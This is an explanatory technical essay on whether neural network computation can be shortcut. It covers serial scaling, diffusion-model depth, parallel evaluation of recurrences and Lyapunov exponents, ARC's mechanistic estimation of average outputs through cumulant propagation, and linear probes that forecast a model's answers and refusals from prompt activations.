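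The theory does limit what probes can predict. Suppose a model solves Rule 110 problems by writing a long chain of thought, and someone trains a probe to forecast the answer from the activations at the end of the prompt. The probe and the forward pass over the prompt together have constant depth. If the probe were right for every starting row of every length, Rule 110 would be in TC0 and TC would equal P. So if TC and P differ, the probe must sometimes be wrong. It could still be right nearly all the time on the rows people ask about, and only experiments on forecasting chains of thought can show how often it is right.

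### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that progress on many important tasks requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They use Sudoku as an example. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many squares independently, but in a hard one each square depends on others. Adding people therefore speeds up a stack of easy puzzles but not a single hard one, even if both take the same total work.

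They conjecture that predicting cellular automata, simulating many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial. They argue that the quantities in a school word problem depend on one another like the gates of a circuit, and evaluating arithmetic circuits is P-complete. They also cite an experiment by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, in which one long chain of thought did better on mathematics benchmarks than a majority vote among shorter ones with the same total number of tokens.

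*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (Keiblinger, 2025) tested the idea on short programs whose instructions can jump forward, so you can't tell whether an instruction will run until the previous one has finished. Transformers and Mamba, another design that is easy to parallelise, lost accuracy abruptly as the required depth increased. A one-layer LSTM, a recurrent network that reads its input one item at a time and updates a stored state, stayed accurate for much longer. Both experiments suggest that networks need depth to solve certain tasks, but they provide less evidence about prediction, because forecasting whether a network will succeed at a task may be much easier than doing the task.

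Liu and colleagues state two important limitations. First, their arguments concern the worst case, and a parallel method may handle most cases in practice. A word problem with eight dependent quantities is not hard in the sense of P-completeness. Second, an approximate answer may be good enough, and a parallel method may find one.

Approximation does not always help, though. In 1988, Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis studied circuits made of alternating AND and OR gates. They showed that estimating the depth of the deepest gate with output 1 is P-complete, even to within a constant factor. Liu and colleagues use this result to construct decision problems in which no parallel method can guarantee even a roughly optimal choice. These problems are artificial, so they don't show that approximation usually fails.

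### Diffusion models

A computation can also look much more serial than it is. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, each using the result of the previous one. Liu and colleagues prove that these steps add almost no useful depth. If a diffusion model whose network is in TC0 can solve a problem with high probability, even given infinitely many steps, the problem is in TC0.

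The proof starts from a known bound on how far the model's output distribution is from the ideal one after $T$ steps:

$$\text{error} \le c\left(\frac{d\,(\log T)^3}{T} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\log T}\right)$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\varepsilon$ measures how imperfectly the network has learned to remove noise, and $d$ is the dimension of the set of solutions, roughly how many numbers it takes to specify one. If $d$ does not grow with the problem and $\varepsilon$ is small, a fixed $T$ brings the error below one half for every problem size. A fixed number of constant-depth passes still has constant depth. A majority vote over several runs with well-chosen random seeds then makes the answer reliable. The proof shows that good seeds exist but gives no fast way to find them, so this version of TC0 includes circuits that may be impossible to construct efficiently.

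The theorem does not apply when the network has learned its task badly, or when $d$ grows with the problem, as it may when a diffusion model writes long texts. Practical results so far agree with the theorem. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which image quality stopped improving after about 300 steps and a diffusion language model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. Multiplying layers by steps, which gave the figure of 800,000, can therefore greatly overstate the depth a computation needs.

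### Elapsed time and total work

A computation that cannot be parallelised has a minimum running time, and one that has no shortcut requires a minimum amount of work. Neither property implies the other.

Adding a million numbers in pairs takes only 20 parallel rounds, but getting the exact total still takes 999,999 ordinary additions because every number affects it. By contrast, the KV cache saves most of the work of reprocessing a long text, even if the model is solving a P-complete problem, but the forward passes must still happen one after another.

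Wolfram's thesis of computational irreducibility concerns the amount of computation, so P-completeness does not establish it, although Liu and colleagues list it among the ideas related to theirs. An inherently serial task could still have a surrogate that takes much less computation, such as a much narrower network with the same number of layers.

### Guessing every state at once

Some chains that look serial are easy to shorten, and *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens for one method. The paper considers any system whose state at step $t$ follows from the state before it, $s_t = f_t(s_{t-1})$, including recurrent networks. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer called recurrent networks "inherently sequential", and Keiblinger treats them as strictly impossible to parallelise.

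The method starts by guessing all $T$ states at once. The guesses will not fit together, because $s_t$ will differ from $f_t(s_{t-1})$ at most steps. A procedure called Gauss-Newton reduces these mismatches by replacing each $f_t$ with a straight-line approximation around the current guess:

$$s_t^{\text{new}} = f_t(s_{t-1}^{\text{old}}) + J_t\,(s_{t-1}^{\text{new}} - s_{t-1}^{\text{old}})$$

The matrix $J_t$ contains the derivatives of $f_t$, which measure how much a small change in one state alters the next. Two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to a single linear step, so a computer can combine all $T$ of them in about $\log T$ rounds. It then makes new linear approximations around the improved states and repeats the process.

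Gonzalez (2026) explains in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* that the method never needs more than $T$ iterations. The starting state is known, so the first state is correct after one iteration, the second after two at the latest, and so on. But with $T$ iterations the method would be slower than running the system, so it is useful only if it gets all the states right in far fewer.

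### The role of the Lyapunov exponent

Whether it does depends mainly on what happens to small errors. The largest Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is their average rate of growth per step:

$$\lambda = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\log\lVert J_T J_{T-1}\cdots J_1\rVert$$

An error of size $\delta$ becomes about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after $t$ steps. Gonzalez and colleagues call a system predictable if $\lambda$ is negative, so that errors die out, and unpredictable otherwise. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 per step, an error of $10^{-7}$ reaches size 1 after $\ln(10^7)/0.1 \approx 161$ steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately delays this by only 69 steps. If $\lambda$ is −0.1, an error of size 1 shrinks to $10^{-7}$ in the same 161 steps.

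This is why the method fails on chaotic systems. Suppose the first guessed state is wrong by $10^{-7}$ and every later state follows exactly from the one before it. That first error is the only mismatch in the sequence, but with an exponent of 0.1 the states are completely wrong after 161 steps. The method works only by reducing mismatches, and this one is already close to zero.

Gonzalez and colleagues prove bounds on a quantity $\mu$, whose square root is roughly the smallest mismatch that an error of size 1 in the guesses can cause. If errors grow or shrink at exactly the average rate, the bounds imply that

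$$\sqrt{\mu} \le e^{-\lambda (T-1)} \ \text{ if } \lambda > 0, \qquad \sqrt{\mu} \ge 1 - e^{\lambda} \ \text{ if } \lambda < 0$$

Over 1,000 steps, an exponent of 0.1 makes $\sqrt{\mu}$ at most about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. With an exponent of −0.1, it is at least 0.095 for a sequence of any length. Temporary departures from the average rate change both bounds only by constant factors.

They also prove that the error after $i$ iterations is at most $\chi\beta^i$ times the initial error, where $\beta$ is less than 1. The method therefore always converges, but $\chi$ can grow exponentially with $T$, and the bound is then of little use. When $\chi$ does not grow with $T$, the method needs about $\log T$ iterations of about $\log T$ rounds each, so the total time grows like $(\log T)^2$. For a million steps that is about 400, ignoring constant factors. The simplest systems for which they can rule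 out a large $\chi$ are those that shrink every error to less than a third of its size at each step. In their experiments, $\chi$ did not seem to matter even when errors shrank much more slowly.

### Experiments on predictable and chaotic systems

Gonzalez and colleagues varied the weights of recurrent networks with 100 units to move the exponent from negative to positive. For runs of 1,000 steps, the number of iterations the method needed rose sharply just where the exponent crossed zero. On an Nvidia H100 chip, the method was about ten times as fast as ordinary evaluation for predictable networks, and ten to a hundred times slower for chaotic ones.

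They also ran nine well-known chaotic systems for 30,000 steps. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of moving air, needed all 30,000 iterations. They then built an "observer" for each system, a second system that reconstructs the first one's full state from partial measurements. The observers had negative exponents and needed 2 to 14 iterations (3 for Lorenz).

The exponent does not determine the exact number of iterations. Two of the chaotic systems, Thomas and Rössler, had the same exponent to two decimal places, but one needed 12,747 iterations and the other 29,288. A system can also be unstable in places and still need few iterations. A simulated particle that moved randomly between two wells amplified errors while it was between them, but its average exponent was negative, and 10,000 steps took at most about 35 iterations.

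The speed comes from using more hardware. For a network of 100 units, one ordinary step multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers, which takes about 10,000 multiplications. Combining two linear steps multiplies two matrices, which takes about a million. Each iteration therefore takes at least a hundred times as much computation as running the network once, even when the method produces the answer ten times sooner.

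A negative exponent can also provide a shortcut to an approximate final state. Suppose the exponent is −0.1, errors of every size shrink at that rate, and the inputs are known in advance. One can then skip all but the last 161 steps, start from an arbitrary state, and finish with an error of about $10^{-7}$. A network whose earlier states lose their influence this quickly cannot carry a result through a long calculation, so the shortcut is unlikely to work for networks doing hard serial reasoning.

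A positive exponent does not rule out every shortcut. The rule $s_t = 4s_{t-1}(1-s_{t-1})$, applied to numbers between 0 and 1, is a textbook example of chaos, with an exponent of about 0.69. Yet it has an exact formula, $s_t = \sin^2(2^t \arcsin\sqrt{s_0})$, which gives any later state directly if one knows $s_0$ to enough digits. The negative result of Gonzalez and colleagues applies to methods that work by reducing mismatches, so it does not cover this formula.

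Their theory does not carry over directly to a language model. It assumes that the next state changes smoothly with the current one, but a model's next token either stays the same or changes completely. A small change in the activations usually leaves the token the same, so the derivatives in $J_t$ contain no information about the rare small changes that alter it. A single different token might change the rest of an argument, or the model might still reach the same answer in other words, and the Lyapunov exponent, as defined here, does not distinguish between these cases.

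## The view that average outputs can be calculated from the weights

The averages of a chaotic system may be easy to find even when its state can't be predicted for long. Under the rule $s_t = 4s_{t-1}(1-s_{t-1})$, someone who knows the starting value to seven decimal places can predict the state for only about 25 steps. But from almost every starting value, the state is above 1/2 half the time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, hopes to calculate such averages for neural networks from their weights, at least as accurately as running the network on sampled inputs would with the same amount of computation. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, calls the programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

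ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives safety as the reason for wanting an average. Suppose a second program, the detector, checks a model's outputs and returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The detector's average result is the probability of a catastrophe, and developers could train the model to reduce it. But if catastrophes are rare enough, sampling will never produce one.

ARC gives the example of a catastrophe detector that returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and someone who has studied the network knows that they are independent, so all three hold with probability $10^{-18}$. Estimating this probability by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes only about $10^6$ runs, or $3 \times 10^6$ for all three, and multiplying the results gives a rough answer. This works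 only because the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the detector would return 1 with probability $10^{-6}$, which is a trillion times higher.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC does not expect such a large saving in every case. Its matching sampling principle asserts that some method based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. The principle concerns a network $M_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ and two inputs, a context $c$ and a random input $x$. For every network design there should be an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and for every choice of weights a piece of advice $\pi$, whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of the list of weights. The estimator receives the weights, the advice, a context and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It must estimate the average output over all $x$ in time $O(\text{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2)$,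 with an error that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error of input sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 forward passes, and its squared error must be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance of a single output. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it deduces the average from the network's structure.

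The advice describes structure that the estimator would miss if it treated parts of the network as independent. For example, suppose the circuit "($x_1$ and $x_2$) and ($x_2$ and $x_3$)" has random bits as inputs. Treating the two brackets as independent gives an average output of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the true average is 1/8 because both brackets use $x_2$. The advice could include this fact. For a real network, ARC expects the advice to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible to people, since only the estimator has to use it.

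Without the context $c$, the principle would be trivial, because the advice could contain the answer. With a 100-bit context, there are $2^{100}$ different averages, too many to list in the advice. The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts, because a context might encode an arbitrary program, and advice written before anyone chose the program could not include an explanation of how it works.

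According to the principle, good advice exists, but it is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain", in which another program monitors the network's training and builds up the advice as the weights change. This program may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training, it would double the computation needed to produce the network, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

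One of ARC's examples shows why it claims only to match sampling. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits, but only the first 10 affect its output, and its outputs on the 1,024 settings of those 10 bits follow no pattern. With advice, the estimator can ignore the other 90 bits, but it still has to run the circuit on all 1,024 settings. If it has time for only 512 runs, it must guess the remaining outputs, and its error will be only somewhat smaller than sampling's. The principle is compatible with Wolfram's claim that some computations have no shortcut, because the estimator has enough time to run the network as often as sampling would.

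### What counts as mechanistic

Input sampling meets the time limit and, averaged over its random draws, the error limit. The principle is a substantial claim because it requires the estimator to be mechanistic, a term for which ARC has no formal definition. As a working rule, ARC does not allow an estimator to rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

Suppose a rough calculation from the weights gives an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs that the estimator tries. Input sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at $100/2^n$, where $2^n$ is the number of possible inputs, because it would revise its estimate for only those 100 inputs. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator may answer 1 only after receiving that explanation.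 The estimator may check randomly chosen inputs, as long as it does not generalise from them.

The boundary between calculation and sampling is unclear even in finished work. For some networks, Wu and colleagues calculate averages over a single Gaussian variable by evaluating a function at 100 fixed points, and they concede that this arguably counts as sampling. They also accept that their conjecture is bold. It would imply that we can estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules of chess and each network's strategies.

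### Cumulant propagation step by step

The best-developed mechanistic estimator is cumulant propagation, which Wu and colleagues apply to MLPs with random weights. It describes the whole distribution of inputs by its cumulants and passes this description through the network layer by layer, rather than passing through a single input. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order ones include each unit's skew, and the fourth-order ones include a measure of how heavy its tails are. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero, so a short list of cumulants describes a nearly Gaussian distribution well.

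The version that tracks means and covariances works as follows. The input consists of $n$ independent standard normal variables, so the list of means $\mu$ starts at zero and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ starts as the identity matrix. A table of weights $W$ changes them to

$$\mu \to W\mu, \qquad \Sigma \to W\Sigma W^{\top}$$

This step is exact. The activation function $\phi$ is harder to handle, because the mean of $\phi(Z)$ depends on the whole distribution of $Z$. The method replaces $Z$ with a Gaussian variable $Y$ that has the same means and covariances, then calculates the mean and variance of $\phi(Y)$ exactly for each unit. For example, if $\phi$ is ReLU and $Y$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $\phi(Y)$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$.

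For the covariance between two different units, the method uses a Hermite expansion, which writes $\phi$ as a sum of polynomials chosen to suit Gaussian variables:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Y_i),\phi(Y_j)] = \sum_{k\ge 1}\frac{1}{k!}\,\hat\phi_{k,i}\,\hat\phi_{k,j}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Y_i,Y_j]^k$$

The coefficient $\hat\phi_{k,i}$ is the average of the $k$th derivative of $\phi$ at $Y_i$. ReLU has slope 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so its first coefficient is the probability that the unit is active. The method keeps only the term with $k = 1$. If two units are each active half the time, their covariance after ReLU is about a quarter of what it was before. The other terms matter little in a wide random network. At width 256, the correlation between two units in the first layer is typically about 0.06, and its square is about 0.004.

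These two steps alternate through the last table of weights, and the final $\mu$ is the estimate of the mean output. More accurate versions also track third-order and higher cumulants, using a longer formula of the same kind. Versions that track only means and variances date back to at least 1999, and Wright and colleagues published formulas for the covariance version in 2024. Wu and colleagues extended the method to any order and worked out how its error depends on the network's width.

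### A network with two units

In a small example, replacing $Z$ with a Gaussian is the only approximation that has a noticeable effect. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the ReLUs of two independent standard normal variables $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$. The output is 0 whenever $Z_1$ is negative. A quarter of the time, $Z_1$ is positive and $Z_2$ is negative, so the output is $Z_1$, which then averages 0.798. Both are positive another quarter of the time, and the output then averages 0.330. The mean output is therefore (0.798 + 0.330)/4 = 0.282, or exactly $1/(2\sqrt{\pi})$.

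Cumulant propagation correctly gives each $h$ a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi} = 0.399$ and a variance of $1/2 - 1/(2\pi) = 0.341$, so $h_1 - h_2$ has mean 0, variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826. If this difference were Gaussian, the mean of its ReLU would be $0.826/\sqrt{2\pi} = 0.329$, which is about 17 percent above the true mean. Input sampling has the same typical error after about 120 runs of this tiny network.

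The difference $h_1 - h_2$ is far from Gaussian. It is exactly 0 a quarter of the time and has heavier tails than a Gaussian with the same variance. Its fourth cumulant is 0.559, while a Gaussian's is 0. The first correction for this lowers the estimate to 0.313, which is still 11 percent too high.

The Gaussian estimate is more accurate for a wide layer because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms of similar size is close to Gaussian. The fourth cumulant, measured relative to the square of the variance, is inversely proportional to the number of terms. It is 1.2 for two terms and 0.0094 for a unit that adds 128 values like $h_1$ and subtracts another 128. For that unit, the Gaussian estimate is about 0.04 percent too high.

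### Power cumulants

The Hermite expansion fails when the two units are the same. The covariance in the formula is then the unit's own variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the later terms do not shrink either. Cutting off the series at any point therefore leaves some error at every width. For the ReLU of a standard normal variable, the $k = 1$ term gives a variance of 0.25, and adding the $k = 2$ term gives 0.330, while the true variance is 0.341.

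Wu and colleagues avoid the series by using the identity $\mathrm{Var}[\phi] = \mathbb{E}[\phi^2] - \mathbb{E}[\phi]^2$, since they can calculate the mean of $\phi^2$ directly. At higher orders, they rewrite every cumulant in which a unit appears more than once using cumulants of powers, in which each unit appears only once. They call these power cumulants. For two units $i$ and $j$, for example,

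$$\kappa[\phi_i,\phi_i,\phi_j] = \kappa[\phi_i^2,\phi_j] - 2\,\kappa[\phi_i]\,\kappa[\phi_i,\phi_j]$$

where $\kappa$ stands for a cumulant and $\phi_i$ for the activation of unit $i$.

In the network with two units, the wrong variance of 0.25 would have given exactly the right mean, because its error cancels the error of the Gaussian approximation. In the wide layer with 128 values added and 128 subtracted, the Gaussian approximation has almost no error to cancel, so the wrong variance makes the estimate about 14 percent too low. Making the layer wider would not fix this. Wu and colleagues saw the same effect when they removed power cumulants and a related correction from their algorithm. The algorithm's error stopped falling as width increased, and it could no longer compete with sampling.

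### Accuracy and cost

The algorithm tracks cumulants up to order $K$. In a random network of large width $n$, the fourth cumulant of a single unit before its activation function shrinks like $1/n$ and the sixth like $1/n^2$, so leaving out the higher orders causes less error as $n$ grows. Wu and colleagues show that the mean squared error is $O(1/n^K)$, though for odd $K$ the algorithm must also track a summary of the cumulants of order $K+1$. The computation takes time $O(n^{K+1})$, most of which is spent multiplying large tables of cumulants by the weights.

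One forward pass takes time proportional to $n^2$, so sampling reaches a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon^2 = 1/n^2$, sampling takes time $n^4$, while cumulant propagation with $K = 2$ takes only $n^3$. But a slightly smaller tolerance requires $K = 3$, which takes time $n^4$, about as long as sampling. The paper's first theorem therefore guarantees only $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$, the same as sampling. The second theorem covers a "factorized" version of the algorithm, which reduces the time for $K = 3$ and above from $n^{K+1}$ to $n^K$, although its running time grows with the square of the depth. When $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$, this version takes time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, less than sampling by a factor of $n$.

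Both theorems assume Gaussian inputs, a fixed number of layers, and independent Gaussian weights with variance $2/n$. They bound the average error over such random networks as the width grows without limit, so they do not give a width at which the algorithm starts to do better. The tolerance may not shrink faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. The proofs also require polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues expect the results to carry over to ReLU but have not proved it, so the evidence for ReLU networks is experimental.

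### Experiments on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 16 to 256. To find the correct averages, they ran about $2 \times 10^{10}$ random inputs through each network. At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the best versions of their algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000, meaning a thousandth of the squared error for the same number of FLOPs, or the same error for a thousandth of the FLOPs. With 4 hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With 8, the algorithm did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random ones, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Networks with GELU or tanh activations gave similar results.

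The algorithm becomes less accurate with depth because each layer adds error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree with this for large $L$. Doubling the depth would then multiply this bound by 8 when $K = 3$, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth. Narrow networks are also difficult, and tracking more cumulants in them sometimes made the estimates worse.

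The FLOP counts are partly hypothetical. A table of cumulants contains many repeated entries, and the experimental program processes them all, but Wu and colleagues exclude this redundant work from their counts. In actual running time, the algorithm still beat sampling at 2 hidden layers, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that it often lost in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to unoptimised code and expect better software to bring running time much closer to the FLOP counts.

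The results for rare events matter most for ARC's purpose. In a network with 4 hidden layers, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output became a probability. The algorithm, with $K = 3$, used about as many FLOPs as sampling with 5,695 runs. When the probability is below one in 5,695, sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero, because it usually finds no cases and greatly overestimates the probability when it does find one. The algorithm's typical error was under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times lower than that, or about two in a million. It was more accurate than every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower, and below that no method did much better than guessing zero.

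One of the alternatives used sampling to estimate the mean and variance of the last unit before the threshold, then assumed its distribution was Gaussian. It did worse than the full algorithm because the probability of an extreme value depends strongly on skew, which a Gaussian lacks. It helped to estimate the skew by sampling too, but cumulant propagation calculated the skew more accurately.

### Training on a calculated average

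Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, one can also use it to train a network. Wu and colleagues trained a small "student" network, with hidden layers of width 8, to imitate a random "teacher" of width 16. They treated the two as a single larger network that receives the same input twice. Cumulant propagation gave the means, variances and covariance of the student's output $A$ and the teacher's output $B$, and from these they calculated the average squared difference:

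$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[B])^2 + \mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[B] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[A,B]$$

They then adjusted the student's weights to reduce it, without running either network on any input.

The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than one trained in the ordinary way on 36 random inputs per step, which took a similar number of FLOPs. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Sampling errors vary from step to step and tend to cancel, while errors in a calculated estimate can push the weights in the same direction every time. The algorithm also has good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

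ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and trained networks to the much harder inductive step. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need extra information about which ones to track. Even very small trained networks are hard to explain fully, and ARC's *AlgZoo* test cases have only 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has opened a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve on the existing algorithms for random networks.

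### Products of random factors

ARC has also tested the matching sampling principle on simpler problems, in which the quantity to average is a product of random factors:

$$M(c,x) = F(c_1,x)\,F(c_2,x)\cdots F(c_k,x)$$

In one of these problems, each $c_i$ is a random direction, and $F(c_i,x)$ is 1 if the input $x$ lies on the positive side of the plane perpendicular to $c_i$, and 0 otherwise. The average is then the probability that all $k$ units of a random one-layer ReLU network are active at once. Treating the units as independent gives $2^{-k}$. The true value varies with the directions, because units with similar directions tend to be active together.

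ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a method that multiplies in one factor at a time. The full product would soon become too complicated to store, so the method replaces it with a simpler function after each multiplication. For the random directions, this function is the closest low-degree polynomial. In general, the method keeps the parts of the function likely to affect the final average most, which it identifies using the known distribution of the remaining factors. Cumulant propagation similarly calculates the next layer's cumulants and drops those not worth the computation needed to track them.

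The method also counts the solutions of random logical formulas made of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". ARC reports that the method roughly matches or beats sampling on both problems, apart from logarithmic factors. It is still behind sampling on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones, which is the number of ways to pick a 1 from every row without using any column twice. These results are less certain than the theorems about MLPs because ARC has released them as working notes rather than a finished paper.

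### What the calculation saves

Cumulant propagation goes through the layers in order, because it needs the cumulants of each layer to calculate those of the next. Its sequential depth therefore grows with the number of layers, like that of a forward pass. Input sampling can run all its inputs in parallel, so with enough hardware it needs no more sequential steps than cumulant propagation. Cumulant propagation reduces the total work by replacing many forward passes with one larger calculation. The results of Wu and colleagues are consistent with the view that long chains of dependent steps are hard to shorten.

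The calculation also gives no information about the output on a particular input. In the network with two units, the mean output is 0.282, but the output is 1 when $(Z_1, Z_2)$ is (2, 1) and 0 when it is (1, 2). An operator needs a different kind of surrogate to predict whether a model will answer a specific question correctly.

An average can be easy to find even when individual results seem to have no shortcut. Wu and colleagues suggest testing their conjecture on the average behaviour of cellular automata, and the simplest such average for Rule 30 can be found without simulation. Each step either copies or flips the left neighbour's old value, so flipping the leftmost starting cell that can influence a later cell always flips that later cell. If each starting cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is every later cell, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a particular starting row.

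## The view that early activations reveal the output

People use probes to try to predict a model's answer to a particular question from the forward pass over the prompt, before the model generates any of it. The activations at the last prompt token determine the probabilities for the first token of the answer, and the stored activations of the whole prompt influence every later token. If these activations already determine some property of the answer, a probe may be able to detect it.

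Although developers train language models mainly to predict the next token, the activations might also contain information about a token 200 places later, because the best next token often depends on what will follow. For example, if a story is about to introduce an animal, "an" is a good next word for an owl but not for a fox. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, argue that models therefore develop "response planning", meaning that activations at the end of the prompt encode properties of the whole answer.

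### How to build a probe

The researcher runs the model on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts and, for each one, saves the activations of one layer at the last prompt token. These form a list of numbers, $h$. The model then answers as usual, and the researcher records the outcome, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The probe is a formula that turns $h$ into a probability. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026), which predicts whether a problem will be hard for a model, uses the standard one:

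$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with $w = (1.2, -0.8)$ and $b = -0.5$. For $h = (2, 0.5)$ the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. For $h = (0.5, 1.5)$ the sum is −1.1 and the probability is 0.25. A program fits the probe by adjusting $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible.

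A real layer has thousands of activations, often more than there are prompts. Di Cicco had 2,560 activations and only 444 tasks. With those numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit the recorded outcomes perfectly, even if they are replaced with coin flips. A good score on the training prompts is therefore not evidence that the activations predict the output, so the probe has to be tested on held-out prompts.

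Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use a simpler probe. They average the activations for the questions that the model answered correctly, do the same for those it got wrong, and subtract to get a direction, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$. The score of a new question is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score is not a probability, but AUROC only requires a ranking.

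This kind of probe performed well with only 160 examples and matched its best results with 2,560. Fitting it took under three minutes on an ordinary processor. Most of the computing time, about 160 hours on Nvidia chips, went into running the models to collect activations and answers. Activations from early layers were of little use, and the best layer was usually in the second half of the network.

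### Earlier work

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer to a question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues count this among the closest precursors of their probe, but point out that the models were proprietary and that nobody released the code. *Future Lens* (2023), by Koyena Pal and colleagues, tested how well the activations at a single token predict several of the following tokens. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024), Daniela Gottesman and Mor Geva used a model's activations for a named subject to predict how well the model would answer questions about it.

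### Predicting answers and refusals

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, use probes to avoid generating chains of thought. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B is given a two-option question about osteoclasts, a type of bone cell. It generates an explanation that these cells break down bone tissue and then outputs option B. A probe on the 18th of the model's 32 layers is meant to predict the "B" from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model generates the explanation.

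On some datasets such forecasts are often wrong, so the probe makes one only when its confidence passes a threshold. Below it, the model writes its chain of thought as usual. Ashok and May used separate validation data to find the lowest threshold at which at least 90 percent of the forecasts matched the model's eventual answer. On 27 datasets, including multiple-choice questions, sentiment analysis and fact-checking, this method reduced forward passes by 65 percent on average. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points, and on average it rose slightly. When the probe mispredicted the model's answer, that answer was often wrong.

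The method also predicted refusals. On WildJailbreak, a collection of malicious and harmless requests, the probe made confident forecasts for 83 percent of the prompts, and over 90 percent of those forecasts were right. On a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, it made confident forecasts for only about 15 percent. Predicting whether the model would follow a required JSON format was harder still. The probe made no forecasts on one of three datasets, and on another its forecasts matched the model's behavior only 84 percent of the time, so the method does not always meet its 90 percent target on new data.

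The 65 percent saving in computation is relative to writing out every chain of thought. An operator could also save most of that computation by telling the model to answer immediately, and a task such as judging whether a review is positive may not need an explanation. A small text classifier might do the same task without the language model. The experiment therefore shows that the activations often predict the eventual answer, but not that using a probe takes the least computation.

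Dong and colleagues tested a wider range of properties in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained probes, small networks with one hidden layer, to predict the length of an answer, the number of steps in a solution, the animal a story would introduce, the option the model would choose after an explanation, whether an answer would be right, and whether the model would correctly accept or reject a factual claim. The probes predicted all six better than chance. They also predicted answer length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it themselves.

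Chance is a weak baseline, though, because the prompt alone can help predict the output. A request for an essay usually produces a longer answer than a request for a date, and a story whose opening sentence is about a pond is more likely to feature a frog than a camel. Dong and colleagues did not compare their probes with a predictor that reads only the prompt, so their results do not show how much the activations contribute. They also acknowledge that they have not established whether the activations they detect influence the answer, so "planning" remains an interpretation.

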